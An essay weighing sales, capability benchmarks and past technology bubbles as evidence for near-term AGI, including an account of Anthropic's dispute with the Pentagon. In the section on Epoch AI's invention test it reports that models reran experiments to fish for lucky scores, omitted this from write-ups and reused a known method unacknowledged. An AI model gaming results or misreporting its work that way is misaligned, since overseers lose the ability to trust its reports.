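Many people who expect AGI soon would agree that sales are the wrong evidence. They rely on tests of what models can do, the best known being METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

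In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, whereas the doubling time from 2019 to 2025 was around seven months (METR, 2026). If the faster rate held for another year, horizons would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

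Measurements like these have changed forecasters' minds. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from five, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although it comes from different tasks. The measurements are also quite uncertain, as METR's range for the 12-hour model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

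One reason for the uncertainty is that long tasks are expensive to time. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. This makes the level of the horizons less certain than their rate of growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with various assumptions about the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would put the November figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

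Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor doesn't always mean the same gain in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes were almost equally easy for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier progress look less impressive, but not the progress since March 2025, when the best models were already past that easy range.

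METR's choice of tasks is the most important limit on what its results show about AGI. METR can grade most of the tasks automatically, and labs can train models on the same kind of problem by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and cautioned that other abilities might not have sped up as much. METR tried to test some of these other abilities. It asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

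METR finds that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. But AGI as most people define it requires good judgment in many fields, and a time horizon measured on software tasks can't show how close models are to that. Sales have a similar bias, because customers buy most readily where they can check the work.

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI has published figures on the messier tasks its researchers actually give to AI agents. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed without human help 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied a lot with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at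 75 percent of those that involved complex code for running models.

The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, and some used up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI could have used that computing for something else, so it evidently considers the agents worth a great deal even though they fail at more than half of these tasks. An agent can be worth keeping with a failure rate that would probably get a person fired, if its failures are quick to spot and it can try again.

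These figures are much lower than METR's tests might suggest. OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time on tasks of roughly three hours, while the best models in METR's tests do so on tasks about nine times as long. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a larger gap at an 80 percent success rate. He extrapolated METR-style horizons from another index of AI ability, and these were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data on the same models and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Naam concludes that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rely on tests that leave out the difficulties of real work.

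Naam's comparison has weaknesses, some of which he discusses. The index may not convert well into time horizons, and researchers may give agents tasks that nobody could complete, which would make real work look harder for AI than it is. Anthropic has published less of this kind of data, so its models could be further ahead. But the gap is too large to treat a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do three days of a researcher's ordinary work. OpenAI's figures partly support both sides, since agents still failed at most of these tasks in October but completed twice the share they had seven months earlier.

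### Epoch AI's test of invention

An AI that could invent better ways to train AI would matter more for AGI than one that only carried out instructions, because it could speed up the development of its successors. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of this ability. Epoch AI chose a training method that people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent one that worked as well. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on a specialized AI chip and no internet access.

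Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it slowed training so much that its share fell to 15 percent after adjusting for the extra time. Sol seems to have achieved this by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and they mostly left this out of their write-ups. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

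The human method was probably in the newer models' training data, which made their task easier. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method without acknowledging it, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye infer that models have trouble both coming up with research ideas and carrying them out.

The test covers only one demanding invention. Epoch AI chose a method that had already succeeded, and plenty of human researchers with the same computing budget would also have failed to match it. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier would have. Still, the result illustrates why sales are a poor guide to AGI. Almost none of the businesses that found these models worth paying for needed one that could invent a new training method.

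The dishonest write-ups are a different kind of problem because they resemble the overselling in defense programs. A manager who read only the favorable reports would have thought the research was going well. Epoch AI found otherwise by checking the experiments. This took skilled people's time, which reduced the value of having a model do the work.

### How revenue pays for research

Sales can bring AGI closer even if they are weak evidence that it is close. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue minus the cost of serving its customers exceeded its spending on computing for future models by about $4 billion.

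This income makes the research less dependent on investors' belief in AGI. Without sales, a lab has to keep persuading investors that a breakthrough is coming, much as a weapons program has to persuade Congress. A lab with paying customers can continue some of its research through a fall in the stock market, although a company with Anthropic's computing commitments would still have to be careful.

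Revenue also influences what the labs work on. If customers had mainly wanted companion chatbots, sales might have pulled research away from AGI. Instead, businesses pay heavily for coding tools, which AI researchers also need. An improvement that Anthropic makes for a bank's programmers can also help Anthropic's own staff run experiments. Electricity powered the factories that built generators but did not help design better ones, so the comparison with earlier normal technologies is weakest here.

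OpenAI is trying to use this connection. In September 2026 it announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at the company still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. At Anthropic, AI may already have helped double the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though the company redacted most of the key evidence.

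More money helps only if a lack of computing and research labor is holding back AGI. In a survey published in March 2025 and cited by the AI Now Institute, 76 percent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The respondents hadn't seen the progress of the following twenty months, and labs can also spend their revenue on new approaches. But if an essential idea is missing, customers' money may pay for many better products before anyone finds that idea.

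## Whether private investors have screened out oversold technologies

Defenders of the commercial-origin reply can claim that private investors would have refused to fund the rail gun or the Airborne Laser, or at least stopped paying sooner. Frontier AI is too young to test this claim. Five other technologies provide a better test because each drew large sums from private investors and had backers who promised much more than customers had yet seen.

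### Expert systems and Lisp machines

An expert system is a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists. A bank might ask its best loan officer how she makes decisions, and programmers would turn her answers into hundreds of rules, such as asking for collateral from anyone who has missed two payments. In the 1980s, researchers from MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon founded companies to sell expert systems. Other companies sold Lisp machines, computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language many AI researchers used.

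Their backers expected a very large market. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis on these companies, reports that forecasts from 1986 put 1990 AI sales at $2 billion to $12 billion. Actual sales were around $400 million. *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) reports that Wall Street also predicted a $4 billion market for expert systems, but the actual market was roughly a tenth of that size.

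Early customers had some reason to be enthusiastic. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer maker, used a system called XCON to work out which components each order required. At its peak, XCON handled 80,000 orders a year. Estimates of what it saved DEC range from $25 million a year, in *A History of AI*, to $40 million, in *The AI That Saved a Company $40 Million a Year*. The trade newsletter *Expert Systems Strategies* reported that corporate buyers had built a few systems and "found that the technology works".

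Other companies struggled to repeat DEC's success. A buyer had to write its own rules and connect the software to its existing databases, which usually required programmers who knew Lisp. Such programmers were scarce and expensive, so many companies built a prototype but never used it. The rules also needed constant upkeep. XCON eventually took 59 technical staff to maintain and still fell behind DEC's changing products. Gill tracked commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalog and found that by 1992 companies had stopped using most of them, though about a third were thriving.

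Some customers bought for fear of being left out. Phillips cites a 1986 study in which most financial executives were "less than enthusiastic" about expert systems, but many said they couldn't risk staying out. Symbolics, the largest maker of Lisp machines, sold many to people who didn't know what to do with them. It once shipped a new model that didn't work yet in order to book the sales, and fixed the machines afterwards.

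The investors did badly. Lisp Machines Inc. raised $40 million despite sales of only $10 million in 1984, and went bankrupt in 1987. Symbolics raised more than $70 million in venture funding and went bankrupt in 1993. Both had lost customers to cheaper general-purpose computers that could run the same kind of software. Some early investors may have avoided losses, since several AI companies went public while interest was high.

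The government made a similar mistake at the same time. The failed $1 billion program that Ciocca and colleagues cite as a warning was Strategic Computing, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran from 1983 to 1993. They note that computer scientists criticized it as unrealistic from the start. According to War on the Rocks, DARPA tried to advance chips, computer design and AI software together. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of a book on the program, is less critical. It describes mixed results and suggests that many of the program's goals were premature.

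So companies spending their own money judged AI no better than DARPA did. But the two groups of buyers were not independent, because DARPA's research money made up a large part of the AI market. When the agency cut that money in the late 1980s, companies used to government contracts struggled to survive on corporate customers alone. This case therefore can't show how a purely private AI industry would have done.

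DEC's experience also shows why satisfied customers can be poor evidence for a forecast. XCON was useful and DEC had good reason to pay for it, but the forecasts for the whole industry were still five to thirty times too high.

### The telecom fiber boom

In the late 1990s telecom companies laid huge amounts of optical fiber, which carries data as pulses of light. The fiber worked, and engineers were finding ways to send many streams of data down the same strand, each on a different color of light. But the companies overestimated how much data people would send.

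Market analysts and the press reported that internet traffic was doubling every 90 to 100 days. A history published by the optics society Optica traces the claim to a 1996 report from the telecom company WorldCom. People forgot this source as they repeated the number. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), a blog post whose full title puts the cost of the error at $200 billion, cites a 1998 Commerce Department report that also made the claim. The department's source was a phone interview with someone at the market research firm JD Power.

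Traffic was actually doubling about once a year, according to Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*. At that rate, traffic grows 16-fold in four years, whereas doubling every 100 days would increase it about 12.5-fold in one year and about 25,000-fold in four. A company that planned its network for traffic to double every 100 days would have built far too much.

An internet company could test its own connection but could not measure traffic on anyone else's, because network operators kept those figures private. CAIDA, a research group that studies internet traffic, says reliable data took five years to emerge. Even without that data, a skeptic could have seen that the claim that traffic was doubling every 90 days was absurd. CAIDA calculated that six years of growth at that rate would have multiplied traffic by 16 million, at a time when most people were still using slow modems for about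 an hour a day.

Investors also had a public warning. In early 1998 Odlyzko reported that AT&T's internet traffic had only doubled during the previous year, but few people in the industry paid attention. Although investors had money at stake, they went on believing the higher, less accurate growth figure for about two more years.

ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* reports an estimate that 95 percent of the fiber was unused in 2001. Shares in Corning, which makes optical fiber, fell from more than $100 in October 2000 to about $2 two years later. Many telecom companies went bankrupt, so their lenders lost money along with their shareholders.

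Society may have done better than the investors. Quinn and Turner, in *The Bubble Triangle*, list fiber optics among the technologies that past bubbles helped to finance, and note that a bubble can fund projects that a more efficient market would not. The economist Randall Morck argues that manias may counteract a chronic shortage of investment in innovation, even though the people caught up in them lose money. If they are right, private markets sometimes help new technologies because investors judge them badly. That is a reason to favor private funding, but it also makes such funding weaker evidence that a forecast is correct.

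### Iridium

Iridium, backed mainly by the electronics company Motorola, promised a phone that would work anywhere on Earth by connecting to satellites instead of ground towers. Partners such as Telecom Italia and France Telecom put hundreds of millions of dollars into ground stations, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Iridium*, and The Space Review values the whole system at $5 billion. Nearly all of this had to be spent before the first customer could make a call, because worldwide coverage required satellites over the whole planet.

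Iridium began commercial service in November 1998. American customers were charged $70 a month plus $4 to $8 a minute, according to a case study from NYU Stern. Iridium had expected to sell phones to business travelers who wanted to call home from Paris or London, but by then an ordinary cell phone worked in both cities. According to Iridium's own history, the company needed a million subscribers in its first year and had 62,000 after nine months. It filed for bankruptcy in August 1999.

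Customers quickly rejected the phone, but Lehman Brothers, whose analysts were paid to assess the company, still rated its stock a "buy" in July 1999, a month before the bankruptcy. Investors had committed their money years before customers could compare the phone with its alternatives, so they had to guess what those alternatives would be.

The Pentagon was involved with Iridium before and after it failed, and misjudged it about as badly as private investors did. The original business plan had always included the US government as a major buyer, according to TerraDaily's *US Defense Rescues Iridium From Fiery Death* (2000). In April 1999 the Defense Department gave Motorola a $219 million contract for phones, pagers and airtime, and Nextgov's *DOD out millions with Iridium* (2000) reports that the department lost most of what it had invested.

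Motorola planned to let the Iridium satellites burn up in the atmosphere unless someone made a suitable offer. In December 2000 a group of investors bought the system for $25 million, or half a cent for every dollar of its original value. The Pentagon wanted to keep it running because no other low-orbit system covered the whole planet, according to an archive page from the Clinton Library. The Pentagon gave the investors' new company a two-year contract worth $72 million, nearly three times the purchase price. The contract covered 20,000 government users, according to the Department of Defense's *U.S. military buys airtime on Iridium satellite system* (2000), so the price works out to $150 per user per month.

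The new owners later made a profit. They had the same satellites as the old owners but far less debt, and a government customer that needed to make calls from deserts and oceans rather than cities. The technology worked as the engineers had promised. The first investors lost their money because they misjudged who would want the service and how much those customers would pay.

### Theranos

Theranos most resembles a weapon that doesn't work. Elizabeth Holmes founded the company in 2003 and said its portable analyzer could run a full range of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. Courthouse News reports that Theranos had raised more than $100 million by 2010 and its estimated value reached $9 billion by 2014. In 2013 the company signed a deal with the pharmacy chain Walgreens.

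The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged in 2018 that Theranos had raised more than $700 million through "an elaborate, years-long fraud". According to the SEC's *Elizabeth Holmes, et al. and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani* (2018), the company's analyzer could complete only a small number of tests. Theranos ran most of its patients' tests on other companies' machines. It had told investors to expect more than $100 million in revenue in 2014, but its operating revenue that year was a little over $100,000. Holmes settled without admitting or denying the charges, but in 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

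Patients had almost no way to catch this, because a cholesterol test gave them only a number. To check it, they would have had to pay another laboratory for a second test, and if the results differed, they might not have known which was wrong. Theranos also tested some patients' blood on competitors' machines, and those patients might have received correct results and concluded that the new device worked.

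The investors could have insisted that an independent laboratory compare the device with standard equipment. They could also have called the Pentagon to ask about one of Theranos's most impressive claims, that the military was using its analyzer in Afghanistan and on medical helicopters. The SEC found that the military had never deployed it. This part of the fraud counts against the commercial-origin reply, because Theranos used a fictitious government customer to reassure private investors.

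The Wall Street Journal exposed Theranos in 2015 by reporting that the company was running some of its tests on competitors' machines, and the SEC brought charges more than two years later (Fortune 2018). By 2015 Theranos was twelve years old and had raised more than the Navy spent on its rail gun. Like the congressional auditors who criticized missile defense, the reporters had no stake in the product's success.

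### Driverless cars

Judged by their deadlines, driverless cars would have looked like hype. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Both were wrong. DARPA had already paid for research on self-driving vehicles in the 1980s, under its Strategic Computing program.

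Driverless taxis are now an ordinary commercial service in some American cities. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities. Tens of thousands of people had signed up beforehand (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In November, according to Sacra, Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles and provided more than 500,000 trips a week, or about 18 per vehicle per day. In May 2024 it had provided 50,000 a week.

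Outsiders can test much of this. Passengers know whether the car got them there, and California requires Waymo to report its trips and collisions. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses these reports to show that Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier. In the third quarter, Waymo reported six collisions per million miles, including minor contact, the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable state figures. Waymo (2026) also publishes safety data and methods covering 270 million miles of autonomous driving.

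But the same reports show that Waymo's cars had no passenger for 47.9 percent of their miles in California that quarter, up from 41.1 percent the previous quarter, and that staff at a remote center helped the cars about four times per hundred rides. The company had also stopped using freeways for more than two months. Growth may have slowed, since Waymo announced 500,000 weekly rides in March and was still saying "over half a million" in November, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

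Investors in robotaxis have made money only on paper. Sacra estimates that Waymo's annualized revenue was $355 million in February 2026, or about $17 per ride. Waymo has raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, about 350 times that revenue. Other companies gave up, including General Motors, which stopped funding robotaxis at its subsidiary Cruise in December 2024 after years of heavy spending.

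Waymo's funding looks less like an open market than the reply implies, because for its first decade Waymo depended mostly on one rich owner. Human Progress' *Waymo has doubled its weekly paid robotaxi trips since May* quotes a report that Alphabet committed another $5 billion in 2024, fifteen years after the project began. A typical venture fund has to return its investors' money in about ten years, so one that had backed Waymo in 2009 would have wanted to sell in 2019, when the service had very few paying passengers. Alphabet's patience was closer to the Pentagon's with GPS than to a venture fund's, and doubters turned out to be wrong about both technologies.

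The skeptics were right about the dates, though. A forecaster in 2012 who expected driverless taxis several years later than Brin did would have been correct, despite being called a pessimist. Comparing AGI to earlier hype is also partly about timing, and this case shows that a technology can be badly oversold for ten years and then arrive.

### Frontier AI beside the five cases

The table compares the cases by whether the technology worked, whether customers paid for it repeatedly, whether outsiders could test it, and whether investors profited.

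| Case | Did it work? | Did customers pay repeatedly? | Could outsiders test it? | Did investors profit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems and Lisp machines | Yes, for narrow uses | Some did, but most systems fell out of use | Buyers could test their own systems | Backers of the main Lisp machine makers lost heavily |
| Telecom fiber | Yes | Yes, but for a fraction of the capacity | The fiber, but not the traffic forecast | Late investors lost heavily |
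| Iridium | Yes | Too few did | Only once the satellites were in orbit | The first owners lost, the second profited |
| Theranos | No | Hardly any revenue | No | No |
| Driverless cars (Waymo) | Yes, years late | Probably, at over 500,000 trips a week | Largely | On paper |
| Frontier AI | Yes, for many tasks, but AGI is unproven | Yes, so far | The models, but not the AGI forecast | Large gains so far, mostly on paper |

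Frontier AI is least like Theranos, because users would soon notice if a company had faked its model's present abilities. Theranos's technology was the only one of the five that didn't work, and also the only one that outsiders couldn't test. This gives the reply some support, but it is better evidence that open testing exposes false claims than that private investors do, since Theranos's investors were also private.

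Fiber networks are the closest match to frontier AI. In both cases the product works, customers pay for it every month, and investors are betting on a forecast that those payments can't confirm. AI investors are worse off in one respect, because no AI company has measured, even privately, how far away AGI is. Someone at each telecom company knew how much traffic its network carried, and a regulator could have made them all publish it.

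Iridium's customers could not try the product until investors had paid for all of it. AI companies sell each model while they develop the next, so they can learn of poor sales before they have spent everything. But some of their data centers take years to build and must be paid for before customers can use them, as Iridium's satellites were.

The private failures weren't noticeably quicker or cheaper than the military ones. Symbolics lasted about thirteen years and Theranos lasted twelve before it was exposed, compared with fifteen for the rail gun. Iridium cost about ten times as much as the rail gun, though much less than Future Combat Systems. Iridium failed within a year of its launch, probably sooner than a Pentagon program would have ended, but it had been spending money for years by then.

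These comparisons can't give a failure rate. People remember the five cases because they were dramatic or illustrate a point. Choosing cases such as the microprocessor, the search engine and the smartphone instead would make private investors look like excellent judges.

The cases also leave out the bad proposals that investors rejected. Suppose investors hear 100 bad proposals, reject 95 and lose money on the other five. They have screened very well, but anyone who studied only the companies they funded would find nothing but mistakes. Proposals that nobody funded seldom leave records, so historians can rarely count them.

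Investors can also lose money on a company without having judged it poorly. An investor who puts $10 million into each of ten companies can lose everything on nine and still double the total if the tenth returns $200 million. A technology with a 10 percent chance of success is a sensible purchase for this investor.

### Research on technology bubbles

A larger sample has to include technologies that did not cause a bubble, because finding an exciting story behind every bubble would mean little unless the other technologies had duller stories. The business scholars Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch therefore studied 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, whether or not they had set off a bubble. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, they then tested their theory on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and laparoscopic surgery.

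They find that four conditions make a bubble more likely:

- Nobody knows how companies will make money from the technology, or which companies will.
- Investors can buy shares in "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend closely on that technology.
- A persuasive story leads many people to expect the same future.
- Inexperienced investors can easily buy in.

Whether a technology works does not determine whether investors speculate on it. Radio set off a boom and a crash, and television and the telephone set off less dramatic ones. Goldfarb and Kirsch find no speculation in insulin, even though it transformed the treatment of sick children. Uncertainty about profits can also push prices up, because different investors believe in different ways to make money from the technology.

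Their comparison of Cleveland and London is the best evidence that some private investors do screen technologies. In 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland with electric arc lamps. Wealthy local businessmen who knew him, or knew people who did, financed his company and several others. They could hardly resell their shares, so they had to care about long-term value. About forty dubious lighting companies also tried to raise money in the city, but there is little sign that they got much.

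London's investors had access to the same lamps, but the London Stock Exchange listed small companies and let traders settle their accounts every two weeks. So people could buy shares they couldn't afford and hope to sell them before the bill came due. In the first five months of 1882, British electrical companies took in about £7 million. In mid-May, the value of the main British Brush company fell by £600,000 in three days. Goldfarb and Kirsch say the crash contributed to a law that slowed the spread of electric light in Britain.

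The funding was private in both cities, so we learn little just from knowing that a technology is privately funded. It is more useful to know whether the investors understand the technology, and whether they can and plan to sell quickly. AI's investors differ on these points. Google knows a great deal about AI and has been slow to sell its stake in Anthropic, though it also profits as a supplier. People who bought Anthropic's shares on the first day of trading may know much less and can sell whenever they like.

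Another study suggests that bubbles are normal for important technologies. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) examined the companies behind 51 major innovations from 1825 to 2000 and found bubbles in the share prices of 73 percent of them. More radical innovations had larger bubbles. Shareholders who held from the start of the bubble to its end still earned more than would be expected from the market's performance. Those who lost money presumably bought near the top.

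Both studies are of limited use for judging AGI forecasts because they cover major innovations, which are mostly technologies that turned out to matter. They show how often investors overpaid for technologies that worked, but not how often they funded ones that never did. If nearly three-quarters of major innovations had bubbles, then signs of a bubble in AI are poor evidence that AI will fail. Those signs would be evidence that AI will succeed only if failed technologies had bubbles less often, and neither sample can show whether they did.

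Goldfarb and Kirsch score technologies from 0 to 8 by how likely they are to cause a bubble, and Goldfarb told the journalist Brian Merchant that AI scores an 8. *Heuristics for assessing how much of a bubble AI is in*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the interview and objects that Merchant didn't seriously consider whether AGI could automate most jobs within a few years, which would justify the investment even if revenue was still small. The objection is right that a large enough payoff would justify the investment. But Goldfarb and Kirsch count a persuasive story as a warning sign because investors in earlier bubbles had one too, so repeating the story about AGI doesn't show that AI is different.

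A more practical objection in the same discussion is that inexperienced investors were much less involved in AI than they had been in internet companies in 2000. That was before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public.

Merchant names aviation and broadcast radio as two of AI's closest matches. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America, the leading radio company, rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929. By 1932 they had fallen 97 percent, to $15, although most American households would soon own a radio. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch, the shares did not recover until the 1960s, when the company was earning most of its money from television.

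## How far frontier AI depends on governments

General Electric set up the Radio Corporation of America in 1919, after US Navy officers urged it to keep an important radio technology in American hands. So radio was partly a government project and partly a commercial one, as is frontier AI. A government can fund the early research, buy the product, own shares in the companies, or regulate them. The argument that frontier AI's commercial origin sets it apart from oversold defense programs depends mostly on who buys the product, because programs such as Future Combat Systems lasted only as long as the Pentagon paid for them.

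### Public research money

Governments paid for much of the early work on neural networks, the kind of program behind every frontier model. A neural network learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. In the late 1950s the US Office of Naval Research funded one of the first, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron. The military was overselling this technology long before private investors took it up. The New York Times reported in July 1958 that the Navy expected the perceptron to lead to a machine that could walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its own existence.

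By the early 2000s most AI researchers had lost interest in neural networks. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its money from governments, began supporting a small group led by Geoffrey Hinton, who still believed in them. In 2012 Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto easily won an image-recognition contest with a neural network that ran on two graphics chips. Google bought their new company in 2013, and in 2017 its researchers published the design that most language models now use. Private companies have paid for most of the expensive work since then.

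Sullivan's remark that the government had very little to do with AI therefore fits the past decade much better than the five decades before it. But the early grants do little to support the comparison with oversold defense programs, because a Canadian grant from 2004 gives nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic a reason to exaggerate today. The history counts more against the view that markets are good at finding important technologies, since public funders kept neural networks going when few investors wanted them, much as the Pentagon did with GPS.

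### Defense contracts beside company revenue

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop ways of using AI in national security work, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). Anthropic's contract was to last two years.

If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million evenly, it would have paid Anthropic $25 million a quarter, or about 1.8 percent of the company's revenue in the quarter when the contract began. By the third quarter of 2026, going by Rijo's figures, the same payment would have been 0.15 percent of revenue, and Anthropic now takes in $200 million in little more than a day.

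Anthropic's contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). SpaceX, by contrast, told investors that strong relationships with US agencies were critical to its business. OpenAI's Pentagon contract is also small relative to its revenue. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in one year, it would have added only about 0.4 percent to OpenAI's annualized revenue of almost $50 billion.

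These figures leave out some indirect sales. Defense contractors sell the government products that include Claude or were made with its help, so the Pentagon also pays for some of Anthropic's work that way. Still, the Pentagon's direct spending on frontier AI is far too small to keep any of the four developers in business.

### State-owned shareholders

Governments own some of the labs' investors. Singapore's state fund GIC co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, and MGX, a fund backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, took part. MGX has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI.

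Like other shareholders, these funds want to make a profit, but they may also want to benefit their countries. Abu Dhabi hopes to become a center for AI, and in 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a very large data-center campus there. A state fund that expects its country to gain jobs, computing power or influence could reasonably pay more for a share than a pension fund would. A high valuation would then partly reflect a government's ambitions rather than the company's expected earnings.

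Mowshowitz calculates from Anthropic's filing that the company had raised $141 billion by the time it applied to go public. Most of its best-known backers, including Amazon and Google, are private. State funds are a large enough group that "privately funded" needs a qualification. But there are several such funds, from different countries, and Anthropic could probably have replaced any one of them, whereas the Army's vehicle program could get its money only from Congress.

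### Sites, power and the Genesis Mission

The US government helps AI companies in ways that don't appear in their revenue. In January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers. That July, the Energy Department chose four federal sites for AI data centers and power plants, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium.

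Land and permits can be worth a lot to a company that is short of computing power. If a data center brings in $10 billion a year and federal help lets it open a year sooner, the company gains $10 billion in revenue without the government buying anything.

The Genesis Mission sounds more like an old defense program. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to connect AI models with the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data. In the order, he compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among 24 organizations that agreed to take part. But the companies had already built their models for other customers and could continue without the mission. Within three months, an Energy Department agency had sent Anthropic stop-work orders because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

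### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms for the military forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these terms for two years and gave the company a top-secret clearance after an 18-month review. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow every lawful use.

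Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be very serious, and that lawmakers hadn't anticipated the surveillance that AI would make possible.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. The two threats were contradictory because they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to buy and too valuable to do without.

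Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the formal designation on March 3. The law he cited is meant for cases where an adversary might sabotage a national security system.

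The formal letter was narrower than the announcement. Amodei (2026) told customers that the letter applied only to their use of Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract, so a company that built fighter jets could still use Claude in its payroll department.

Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief that the dispute went to two courts because the Pentagon had designated the company under two different laws. In California, a federal judge blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled on August 27 that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing them. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The judge also accepted that the Pentagon could buy AI from any supplier it chose.

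The Washington court was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April its judges refused to pause the other designation and called the possible financial harm to Anthropic "relatively contained", according to MeriTalk. They upheld the designation on September 25 by two votes to one. In the majority's view, the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

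Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon had more trouble leaving Anthropic than Hegseth's language suggested. By mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models and said it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Roytburg (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*. In September, officials planned to move the remaining classified work by October, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

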